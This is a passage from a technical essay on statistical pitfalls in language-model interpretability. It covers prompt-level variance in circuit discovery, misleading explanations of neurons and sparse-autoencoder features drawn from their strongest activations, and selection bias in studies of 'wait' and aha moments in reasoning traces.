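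Any test on a mixture of sentence types has the same weakness, even if nobody padded the dataset deliberately. A reader of the note pointed out that other methods of explaining models also have it whenever they summarise behaviour over a selected dataset. The author guessed, without checking rigorously, that differences between the word orders had not unduly distorted the larger set of features that included this one. The example is therefore evidence about a single feature and should not count against the whole analysis.

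### Circuits found from average scores

Many researchers use patching to look for a circuit, a small part of the model that by itself reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. They score every connection between components on each prompt, average each connection's scores over the prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

Averaging connection scores over prompts can combine two mechanisms into one circuit. Suppose one type of prompt depends only on a set of connections P, each with a score of 1, and another type depends in the same way on a separate set Q. In an equal mixture of the two types, every connection in P and Q averages 0.5, so a circuit selected by average score can contain both sets, although each prompt uses only one.

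Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, varies across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they calculated the effects exactly, and often larger than the mean when they estimated them from gradients. If the effects followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of half the mean would make the effect opposite in sign to the mean on about 2% of prompts, and a standard deviation equal to the mean would do so on 16%.

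They then tested how far this variation affects the resulting circuits, measuring overlap by the Jaccard index,

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

When they repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts with replacement, J averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a J of 0.80, or about 89%. Resampling may have changed the circuits more than new wording did because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. The two averages also may not be comparable, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

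The method of combining the scores also affected which connections were included in the circuit. In a task that requires completing a year with a later one, a circuit based on the sum of the scores had 16 connections, all of them in a 28-connection reference circuit. A circuit based on the median had 10 connections, only three of which were in the reference circuit. This could happen if some connections matter a great deal on fewer than half of the prompts, since they would have a large sum and a median near zero. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 20% of prompts.

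### Different sentence templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, took 1,000 prompts for a single task, written in several sentence templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For GPT-2 small on a task that requires matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits depended similarly on the template in another small model and in two other tasks.

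The circuits within each group overlap substantially, so the method is unlikely to have returned a random circuit each time. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a task, because a task can be worded in countless ways. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

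They cite Méloux and colleagues for the observation that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, although the averages above show fairly high overlap after paraphrasing. These findings could both be true, because if two datasets mix the same kinds of prompt in similar proportions, their average scores and circuits will be alike even if each kind of prompt depends on different connections.

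However, circuits with low overlap may still compute the answer in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 75 circuits found in five Pythia models for copying sequences of rarer or more common tokens. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found for one token-frequency range largely worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from runs in one range could also replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single range also returned different circuits, which suggests that many sets of connections describe one mechanism equally well.

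The study repeated part of this test on matching verbs to nouns, with the same outcome. It varied how common the tokens were, whereas Wu and colleagues varied the sentence templates, so the results do not contradict each other. But they do mean that claims about separate mechanisms need stronger evidence. A researcher who finds different circuits for two templates should check whether each circuit works on the other template. The single case in which steering went the wrong way is some evidence that the circuits may not transfer, but it is far from a systematic test.

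### A misleading score for circuits

Some variation between prompts comes from the way researchers score circuits. Let Q be the change in the model's output between the altered and the original prompt, and Q′ the change that the circuit produces alone. The unfaithfulness of the circuit is

U = |1 − Q′/Q|,

which is 0 when the circuit reproduces the full change. If Q is 0.80 and Q′ is 0.60, U is 0.25. If Q is 0.01 and Q′ is 0.21, the circuit again misses by 0.20, but U is 20.

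Wu and colleagues found that the prompts with extremely high values of U were mostly those on which the full model's output hardly changed. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts. On one prompt, U was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they allowed more connections, although a larger circuit should do better.

A few such prompts can dominate an average. If 99 prompts have a U of 0.1 and one has a U of 20, the mean is about 0.3. Large differences in U between prompts don't always indicate different mechanisms, and anyone who compares U across prompts also needs to know the size of Q.

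### How much an average effect can support

Researchers who report averages can answer that variation around the mean doesn't contradict their results, because they claimed only an average effect. Méloux and colleagues, for example, define the target of circuit discovery as the expected importance of each component over a distribution of prompts.

This defence depends on testing the right distribution. In the letter example, the mean effect is +0.5 if A and B are correct equally often, but −0.5 if A is always correct. Chat model users also rarely ask lettered questions. The defence fails too when the harm from a wrong move is greater than the benefit from a right one. If someone steers a model away from dangerous answers, a good average is not enough when the steering makes those answers more likely on a third of the prompts.

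Many claims in this field go beyond an average effect over many prompts. For example, the claim that a feature identifies the recipient of a gift, or that a direction represents honesty, describes what happens within a single run. A mean effect can support such a claim only if the effects on individual prompts are consistent with it.

The opposite danger is to keep dividing the data until every group looks uniform. Suppose the effects follow a single normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Separating the positive effects from the negative ones gives two groups with means of about +1.0 and −0.6, and the variance within the groups is 58% lower than the overall variance. The groups look like two mechanisms, but they aren't evidence of two because the researcher created them by sorting on the result.

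Sorting prompts by other properties can also mislead if many properties are tried. In 20 independent tests of irrelevant properties at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one property will appear to matter. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* raises this concern about removing prompts until the variance is minimal, and about trying many explanations for the variance.

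The answer letter and the order of the names are more credible explanations than such a search would produce, because both were built into the prompts before anyone measured an effect. Automatic grouping needs more caution. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes sorting prompts by their likely mechanism and then finding a circuit for each group, so that averaging does not merge different mechanisms. This avoids the problem with P and Q, but a sorting method can return several groups even when there is only one mechanism. The groups become convincing when they predict the effects on new prompts and a circuit from one group fails on another.

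## Neuron explanations built from the strongest activations

Before researchers steer or patch a unit of a network (a single neuron, a direction or a feature from a sparse autoencoder), they usually want a short description of what it responds to. To get one, they commonly run a large body of text through the model, keep the inputs on which the unit's activation is highest, and name what those inputs share. Because they keep only these inputs, they never see the ones on which the unit fired weakly or moderately.

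In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran 10,000 passages through GPT-2 and other small models and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They then cut text from the start of each passage while at least 80% of the activation remained, which made the pattern the passages shared easier to see.

People can't read examples for every unit in a model, so they often have another language model describe the units. The largest early effort used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL from the five text excerpts that activated each neuron most. In Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, GPT-4o mini labelled one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model "Arabic characters or elements related to Arabic script". The examples on that feature's page come from a single corpus.

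### One neuron in several corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the corpus. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into lists of activations. They studied the 768 values in its final layer often used to represent the whole sentence. Their four corpora contained 624,712 sentences: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

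In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out objects, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each set of sentences suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have little in common.

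Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron or random direction, or ten random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons and 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the model.

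Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This average probably comes from fewer than ten neurons, because the 25 sets cover all four.

### Why the top sentences resemble each other

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that each corpus covers only a small part of English. A simple classifier could accurately identify which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore differ in kind between corpora.

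BERT also gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences at the far end of a direction may be close neighbours that share a topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar a unit's top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for units with a pattern than for units without one (0.026 against 0.010, where 1 is complete overlap). The difference was significant, but both overlaps were small, so the result only partly supports this explanation.

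The third reason is the annotators themselves. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations in that corpus, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers.

Some neurons did have a stable relation to certain words over their whole range of activation, though this was not apparent from their top ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady change in all four corpora, but in about five out of six of these the direction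 was the same in all four. If the directions were unrelated, they would all agree in only one case in eight.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several corpora. Merging the corpora may not be enough. When they compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten of the merged corpus would all come from one of the two, and the pattern from the other would not appear.

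Neo and colleagues reply that their results may avoid the illusion. They used the Pile, a varied collection of smaller datasets, and every list of top passages they checked drew on at least two of these datasets. They also studied only neurons whose output weights favour one particular next word, and they expect such neurons to behave more consistently. These are good reasons to trust their results for strong activations, but Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the rest of each neuron's activation range.

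### Precision and recall of an explanation

An explanation such as "this unit responds to song titles" could refer to any of three probabilities:

P(concept | high activation), the share of the strongest activations that fall on the concept

P(concept | any activation), the share of all activations that fall on the concept

P(activation | concept), the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the unit.

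If we treat the unit as a detector of the concept, the first two are its precision for its strongest activations and its overall precision, and the last is its recall. Some papers instead treat the explanation as a predictor of the unit, which swaps the terms "precision" and "recall".

Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus and its top 20 examples are all song titles (the numbers here are invented). Only 600 of the 10,000 tokens are song-title tokens, and the corpus contains 3,000 song-title tokens in total. The explanation "this unit fires on song titles" then has a precision of 100% on the top 20 examples but 600/10,000 = 6% overall, and its recall is 600/3,000 = 20%. The top 20 examples would be the same if the overall precision were 100%.

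An ordinary unit can produce such a large gap. Suppose the activations on song titles and on other tokens follow bell curves of equal width, but the mean for song titles is three standard deviations higher. Among 600 song titles and 9,400 other tokens, the top 20 will almost always be song titles. Weak activations can therefore look nothing like strong ones even though the unit has no threshold or second mode of operation.

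The label "song titles" is partly right in this example. If the corpus has a million tokens, song titles are 0.3% of the text but 6% of the unit's activations, so they are 20 times more common among the activations than in the text. However, someone who used the unit to find song titles would be wrong 94% of the time and would miss 80% of them.

### Scoring an explanation

Researchers can check an explanation by testing how well it predicts the unit's activation on held-out inputs, which were not used to produce it. But if they hold out only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly in a new sample, the test will confirm "song titles" again, because it repeats the original selection.

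*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows which scores can detect a bad explanation. One example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score covers only the pictures on which the neuron fires, "animal" does as well as "pet", since every pet is an animal. The Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, also counts the three animals that aren't pets, so it is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

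They tested 18 scoring methods by taking a correct concept, adding random inputs until it covered twice as many, and checking whether the score fell. A score based only on the inputs with the strongest activations never fell. The correlation between concept and activation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of real units. When they calculated the same correlation on 25 of the inputs with the strongest activations and 25 random ones, a common way to save money, it fell for only 60%.

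*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Each explanation had originally been scored on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reached, and tested them on sentences chosen to reveal errors. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday.

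Five random excerpts rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, despite being wrong about "2001".

The original scores also did not predict which explanations would do well in the new test (a correlation of −0.1). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

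*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes methods that instead generate new inputs from the explanation and check whether they activate the unit, which estimates P(activation | concept). This catches the error with "2001", but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it favours explanations that are too narrow. If the pet neuron's explanation were "dogs", every generated picture of a dog would activate it, and the test would not show that cats activate it too.

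### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find units with simpler meanings, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is its activation, which is zero on most inputs. There are many more features than neurons, up to 256 times as many in their experiments, so researchers rely heavily on automated explanations.

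Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of examples affects these explanations in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave a language model 40 short passages that activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. The passages were either the 40 with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, or an equal number from each tenth of the activation range. They compared the methods on more than 500 features, scoring each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones.

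In the "detection" test, a second language model reads the explanation and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it. The "embedding" score ranks passages by their similarity to the explanation. A score of 0.5 is the chance level on all three tests. The median scores were:

| Passages used for the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
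|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Equal number from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Explanation of a random feature | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling the whole range improved the first two scores slightly and lowered the third. These changes are small compared with the differences between features. With explanations from the strongest passages, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

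Individual features can show larger effects than the medians, in both directions. Given the strongest passages for one feature, the explainer model described buffers that separate or protect things. Given a wider sample, it recognised that the feature also fired on "buff" and on the name Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the model wrote a clear explanation about food and leftovers from the strongest passages, which scored 0.89. From a random sample, it wrote a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Paulo and colleagues chose these two features as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either failure is.

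Explanations built from the strongest passages were better at rejecting non-activating passages, but their accuracy fell faster towards the weak end of the range. Paulo and colleagues note that a test on only the strongest passages would not have shown this fall. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a related pattern in a test without written explanations. Accuracy stayed high across the activation range for the most interpretable features but dropped more sharply for the others. The strongest examples may therefore be an adequate guide to some features, but identifying those features requires testing weaker activations too.

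Even a score that covers the whole range can hide poor recall if half of the test passages activate the feature. If an explanation leads the second model to accept 60% of the activating passages and 10% of the others, its score is 0.75, about the same as the medians in the table. But Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 0.6% of the accepted passages would activate the feature. Random non-activating passages are also easy to reject because they rarely resemble the activating ones.

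More recent work makes the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds each explanation from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, then tests it on separate articles. The test includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies features of image models, still uses written descriptions based only on the strongest images in its main comparison, although it adds the images with the lowest activations to some of its explanations.

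### Whether strong activations carry most of the effect

One defence of explanations built from the strongest examples is that weak activations hardly matter. If weak activations are mostly noise, the overall precision of 6% in the song-title example counts thousands of cases that make no difference to the model. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee suggest that some small activations are spurious, either because the model has low confidence or because the sparse autoencoder is imperfect. They offer this only as one possible explanation for another result.

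A feature's contribution to its layer, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, is proportional to its activation, so a strong activation has a larger direct effect than a weak one. But there are far more weak activations. If the top 20 activations in the song-title example were each ten times as strong as each of the other 9,980, they would make up only 2% of the total activation. They would have to be about 500 times as strong to make up half.

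In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most, using the image classifier ResNet-50. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most. The top 15 images, the number that one popular explanation method uses, accounted for 0.258% of the total effect on average. This is almost nine times their share of the images, so strong activations matter more, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the effect. The top 2% of images accounted for 10% of the effect, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%.

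The effect was more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for up to 39% of it. It may be more concentrated still in sparse-autoencoder features, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing on the many inputs where it is already zero. The ResNet-50 figures are therefore strong evidence against the defence as applied to ordinary neurons in an image model, but only a reason for caution about features in language models.

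Weaker activations can also have their own meaning. One ResNet-50 neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead assigns each concept to the activation range in which it typically occurs.

Even an accurate description of what activates a unit may not describe what the unit does. When Huang and colleagues patched activations of the GPT-2 XL neurons from one prompt into another, they found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. They also found that, on average, features with low fuzzing scores were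 slightly easier to explain by their effect on the output.

The strongest examples are the right sample when only strong activations matter in use. If a monitor raises an alarm only when a feature exceeds a high threshold, its operator needs to know P(concept | high activation). The operator should estimate this from the text the monitor will read, since the top examples for neuron 221 changed completely from one corpus to the next. If the operator later lowered the threshold to catch more cases, the estimate would no longer hold. In the song-title example, even if all 600 song titles were among the strongest 1,000 activations, lowering the threshold to include all 1,000 would reduce precision from 100% to 60%.

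## Reasoning traces selected by "wait" or a change of answer

Striking examples also shape people's beliefs about how language models reason. The 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out its working before it answers, drew attention to one kind of trace. In these traces, the model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" partway through, drops a failing approach and reaches the right answer. This change of course became known as an "aha moment", and it suggested that the model could notice and correct its own mistakes.

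A single trace of this kind shows that the model can produce one, but not how often it does or whether changing course made the answer right. Suppose a model writes "wait" in 500 of 10,000 traces, and 100 of the 500 end correctly. Anyone looking for an example has 100 apparent insights to choose from. But if 5,700 of the other 9,500 traces also end correctly, the model is right 60% of the time without "wait" and only 20% of the time with it. This comparison requires the traces in which the model changed course and failed, and those in which it never changed course.

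### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collected all three kinds. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They then tested it on 500 maths problems (a set called MATH-500), 130 crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour boards. The model attempted each problem eight times at each of 20 checkpoints and four temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is), which gave 723,200 traces. Two larger models added 320,000 more traces on the maths problems.

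A trace counted as containing a shift if it included a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then changed its plan. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On a sample of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators (κ = 0.79), though the annotators agreed less with each other (κ = 0.42).

Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of all traces. In the small model's traces, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are rare and "generally harmful to accuracy".

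The rate of shifts depends on their set-up as well as on the models. For crosswords, they instructed the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so some of the shifts they call spontaneous were responses to that instruction. On maths problems, they limited the model to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to start again. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, but give two incompatible rates for it on MATH-500: at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the detailed results.

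### Pooling solvable and unsolvable problems

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour board. This matters because the accuracy of a pooled group depends on which problems are in it. If S says whether a trace contains a shift and d is the type of problem, then

P(correct | S) = Σ P(d | S) · P(correct | d, S),

where the sum runs over the types of problem. Shifted and unshifted traces can therefore differ in accuracy only because they come from different problems.

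Suppose there are two types of problem, with 320,000 traces each. The model solves 35% of the first type and shifts in 2% of those traces. It solves none of the second type and shifts in 12%. Shifting does not affect accuracy on either type. Of the 6,400 + 38,400 = 44,800 shifted traces, 2,240 (5.0%) are correct. Of the 595,200 unshifted traces, 109,760 (18.4%) are correct. The pooled data therefore have a gap of 13 points, although there is no gap within either type. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups.

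The invented gap is almost as large as the real one. The separate results for the small model were:

| Problems | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, but only 41% of the unshifted ones did. If the shifted traces had been as accurate as the unshifted ones on every type of problem, they would have been right only 5.2% of the time. The difference in overall accuracy, 2.57% for shifted traces and 16.44% for unshifted ones, is therefore weak evidence of what shifts do.

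The paradox is only partial here, because shifted traces were also less accurate within the maths problems. In the crosswords they were 10.5 points more accurate, but this result is uncertain, because d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro separately analysed what appear to be the same 83,200 crossword traces and found that shifted traces were 6.2 points less accurate.

### Shifted and unshifted attempts at one problem

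The same error can occur within the maths problems, since some are harder than others and the model may shift more often on the hard ones. To allow for this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression in which each problem has its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a(problem) + b · temperature + c · shift.

They converted c into an average change in the probability of a correct answer. On maths problems, the raw gap shrank from −18.4 to −8.3 points for the small model, from −37.9 to −8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from −17.6 to −5.3 for Llama 3.1-8B. All three remaining gaps were clearly different from zero. On the crosswords, the estimate was +3.3 points and could have been chance (p = 0.26), but at the highest temperature alone it was −3.1 (p = 0.03). On the Rush Hour boards, it was practically zero.

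In maths, an attempt with a change of plan is less likely to be right than other attempts at the same problem. But a model may change its plan when the attempt is already failing, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the change did any harm. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts at a problem go well from the start and 40 go wrong. The model changes its plan in four of the failing attempts and rescues one. Accuracy is then 25% with a change of plan (one in four) and 62.5% without (60 in 96), although the changes never hurt and raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 61. The 750-token limit could widen the gap if models that started again ran out of tokens.

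d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter test for an aha moment, which applies to a problem and a checkpoint. All earlier checkpoints must have mostly failed on the problem and rarely shifted, and at the current checkpoint the attempts with a shift must be more accurate than attempts overall. Only 1.79% of samples met these conditions. Even this small figure may include accidents. If one of the eight attempts contains a shift and happens to be the only correct one, the estimated accuracy with a shift is 100%, against 12.5% overall. A search for the best thresholds also produced a puzzling result. At two temperatures, the average gain among the selected maths cases was negative, though the definition requires a positive gain in every case, so the search apparently didn't apply the definition as written.

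The regressions do not weaken the case against the displayed trace. Changes of plan were uncommon in these models, and in maths they usually came before a wrong answer. An intervention would be needed to test whether they caused worse answers.

### Imposed reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On the maths problems, the small model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. They introduce this figure as a gain from reconsidering under high uncertainty, but it covers all 320,000 pairs of maths attempts. Accuracy rose by 0.45 points in the crosswords and 0.01 in Rush Hour.

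This gain is compatible with the low accuracy of traces that contain a spontaneous shift. The model's own output determined which attempts contained a spontaneous shift, and many of those attempts may already have been going wrong. Every attempt received the added sentence, so selection can't explain the difference between the two passes.

In the second pass, 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. A fresh attempt with the same chance of success would have produced about as many changes in each direction, so something in the second pass helped. The added sentence included requests both to reconsider and to work step by step. The step-by-step request could explain the improvement, because it can draw out reasoning on its own. A second pass with only that request would separate the two effects.

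On maths problems, the same procedure raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.0 points but lowered that of Llama 3.1-8B by 4.2, so the claim that imposed reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy" is too strong.

Uncertainty does seem to matter. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured it by entropy,

H = −Σ p · log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each. H is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. They averaged it over each first attempt. In a follow-up with three other wordings, each increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after allowing for the problem and whether the first answer was right. Spontaneous shifts didn't show the same benefit. Among the most uncertain fifth of the small model's maths traces, those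 with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate, and the difference could have been chance once the regression allowed for the problem (p = 0.74).

### Features active just before "wait"

Other researchers look for activity inside the model that precedes a "wait" or a change of answer. Averaging activity backwards from these events shows what usually precedes them, but not how often the same activity occurs without them. The readiness potential has the same weakness.

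Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features. Here the two were the reasoning model and the base model it came from. They cut 620 traces off immediately before the first "wait" and estimated how much each of 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "wait" as the next token:

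contribution of feature j = P(wait) − P(wait with feature j set to zero).

They averaged the contributions and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

This is stronger evidence than an average of the activations, because it estimates each feature's effect on the next token. But all 620 traces stop just before a "wait". A feature that raises the probability of "wait" there might do the same at the start of every sentence, or might be active in thousands of places where the model continues without writing "wait". Ranking the features would also produce a top 50 for any token, including "the". To show that the features signal a coming change of approach, Troitskii and colleagues would have needed matched controls from points where no "wait" followed.

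The interpretations of the 100 features are based on the passages that activated each one most strongly, which reveal little about its weaker activations. The features that promote "wait" were mostly active around "wait" and "But". Those that suppress it were active in more varied places, such as the full stop at the end of the reasoning or a final answer.

They then steered the model with each feature at ten strengths on one problem, which asks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Some of the suppressing features made the model return to its first approach, repeatedly output that it didn't know, or output unrelated facts. The promoting features often produced only strings of "wait", and subtracting them made "wait" disappear.

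A second test used 100 maths problems and four of the features. The model solved 81 of the problems without steering. It solved about the same number when steered with three of the features (84, 81 and 79), but only 61 with the fourth. All four made the answers longer, by 21% to 45% at the median, although one of them promotes "wait" and the other three suppress it. The added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation it changed. Steering with a random direction of the same length would show how much of the effect came from the disturbance alone, but Troitskii and colleagues report no such control. Their interventions show that these features can change what the model writes, at least under strong steering.

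### Jumps in the probability of the answer

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how the probability a model gives to the correct answer changes over a reasoning trace. They cut the trace off at successive points and asked the model for its answer each time. In one example they plot, the probability stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly, with several "wait"s nearby.

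They define the jump as the point where the average over the next four steps exceeds the average over the previous four by the most. As with the breakthroughs in training curves, every trace has such a point. In a trace of about a hundred steps of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest such difference averages more than 1.1. Finding a jump is therefore not evidence that anything sudden happened, though the size of the jump can be.

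Hwang and colleagues measured the distance from the jump to the nearest "wait" on either side. The nearest "wait" will tend to be close to any point in a trace. If "wait"s were scattered at random, one every 200 tokens on average, the closest one before a given point would lie within 100 tokens 39% of the time, 100 to 200 tokens away 24% of the time, and 200 to 300 tokens away 14% of the time. The distribution would peak at the chosen point even though "wait" had no connection with it. Distances measured from random points in the same traces would provide the missing baseline.

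They also measured how much the probability rose in the 384 tokens after a "wait". They compared two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same base model: R1-32B, trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. A rise of more than 80 points was about four times as likely after a "wait" in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B. This difference between the models is real, but the comparison includes only "wait"s that came before the jump, the largest rise in the trace, so the rates are higher than they would be for all "wait"s. They also didn't compare these stretches with others from the same part of the trace that began without a "wait", so the rise might have happened anyway.

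Another part of their study does include traces that ended in a wrong answer. R1-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. This agrees with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results for maths. It also has the same weakness, because harder problems may produce both more "wait"s and more errors.

Hwang and colleagues prevented models from using the tokens associated with incorrect answers, which for R1-32B were "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If". R1-32B's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while blocking the tokens associated with correct answers lowered it only to 80.2%. Words associated with incorrect answers may therefore still help the model, as in the invented case of the four rescue attempts. For s1.1-32B, however, blocking the tokens associated with incorrect answers raised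 accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. Because the test blocked five tokens at once, the results don't isolate the effect of "wait", and Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational.

### Changes of answer without words

Some models do their extra computation without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. Developers trained it to stop after a varying number of passes, so it can answer after any of them. Cui and Ye gave it 260 multiple-choice questions, with the four options in 25 random orders, and recorded the probability of each option after each of 30 passes.

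The researchers recorded every pass of every run and looked for changes of answer afterwards, so the data include runs in which the answer never changed. They counted a run as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row, a different option later did the same, and the model ended on that second option. The model backtracked in 32% of runs.

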